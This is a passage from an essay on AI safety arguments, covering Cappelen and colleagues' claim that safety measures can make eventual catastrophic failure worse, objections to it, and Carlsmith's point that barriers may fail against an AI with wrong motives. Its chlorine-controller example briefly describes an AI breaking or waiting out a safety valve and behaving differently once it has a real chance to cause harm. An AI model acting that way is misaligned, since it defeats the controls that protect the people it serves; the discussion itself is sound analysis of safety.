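They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so their first premise is much stronger than the claim that complex software always has faults. They support it mainly by arguing that every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a switch that cuts the power. They add that safety becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage requires no precision.

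Cappelen and colleagues call people who reject the first premise optimists. An optimist might hope that AI will improve safety as fast as it increases the danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that even if safety keeps pace on average, danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the worse it will be. But not all safety measures need to be precise. A fuse, for example, protects a house by cutting the power, whatever went wrong.

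The argument also changes if failure is likely but not certain. Suppose an early failure is sure to kill 10,000 people without safety measures. With the measures, there is a 90 per cent chance of no failure and a 10 per cent chance of a later, larger one. The measures save lives on average if the later failure would kill fewer than 100,000 people, but not if it would kill millions. The conclusion then depends on estimates that nobody can make with much confidence.

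Others accept that a failure will come but hope to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures can make the date of failure less predictable, which increases the average damage if damage rises steeply the later the failure comes. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while one that is equally likely in year 5 or year 15 does (25 + 225) / 2 = 125 on average. The reply is correct, but a measure that also halved the damage at every date would reduce the average to 62.5. Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the cliff could both prevent falls and soften them, and might be a great idea.

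A third group, the holists, object that later failures matter too. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack is larger, but it is clearly right. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that disasters involving AI, unlike these attacks, may not be independent, because a small one might lead people to prevent a larger one. Safety measures could also make AI more attractive to investors and so bring the large disaster closer.

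Some holists hope that people will learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could learn fast enough, and say that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI is just as capable after a failure. Unless people then withdraw it or slow its development, AI will keep becoming more powerful, and skipping safety measures will only add an early disaster to the later one. The case for skipping them therefore depends on people learning from early failures.

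The third premise is also false for some safety measures. A commenter on the paper by Cappelen and colleagues pointed out that the paper overlooks pausing or halting development, the main measure Yudkowsky recommends, which would keep AI less powerful. Cappelen and colleagues do mention a ban on some research as a possible consequence of their argument. Their reasoning is most persuasive against measures that make AI just reliable enough for companies to give it more power, without making its worst failures less likely or less harmful.

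### No failures and no catastrophic failures

Yampolskiy wants a safety machine that never makes a mistake. *Safe AI and moral AI* argues against defining safety as never harming anyone in any way. A more modest aim is to prevent catastrophic failures while accepting ordinary ones.

Suppose an AI controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water. To rule out all failures, engineers would have to show that it always chooses the right dose, whatever the weather and the state of the river. But they can prevent chlorine poisoning by installing a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose. This works even if the AI's goals are completely wrong, provided it cannot replace the pump or get at the chlorine some other way.

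The small pump prevents only one kind of disaster. Too little chlorine could let disease through, so the engineers also need an alarm that tests the water and closes the supply. They can list most of the ways a chlorine controller could cause a disaster, but nobody could complete such a list for a general assistant with internet access, just as Jilk argued that nobody could list every way to kill.

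Adding a separate barrier, such as a safety valve, can make catastrophe much rarer than ordinary failure. Like Lean's proof checkers, the barrier protects better against accidents than against an adversary. An AI that wanted to poison the town could break the valve or wait for it to fail.

Catastrophic failures are also harder to rule out by testing, because nobody can responsibly let an AI cause catastrophes to measure how often they happen. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another of Carlsmith's 2025 essays, explains that developers can watch how an AI behaves when it has no real chance to do catastrophic harm, but then have to predict how it will behave when it does have the chance.

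With a system like the chlorine controller, engineers can rule out catastrophe much more easily than they can rule out all failures, because they can identify the possible disasters and build reliable barriers against them. If an AI can get around any barrier people build, its motives are the only remaining protection. Carlsmith says those motives could still be wrong in many ways. But developers would need to be sure that none of the errors would lead to catastrophe, and they have no safe way to test that directly.
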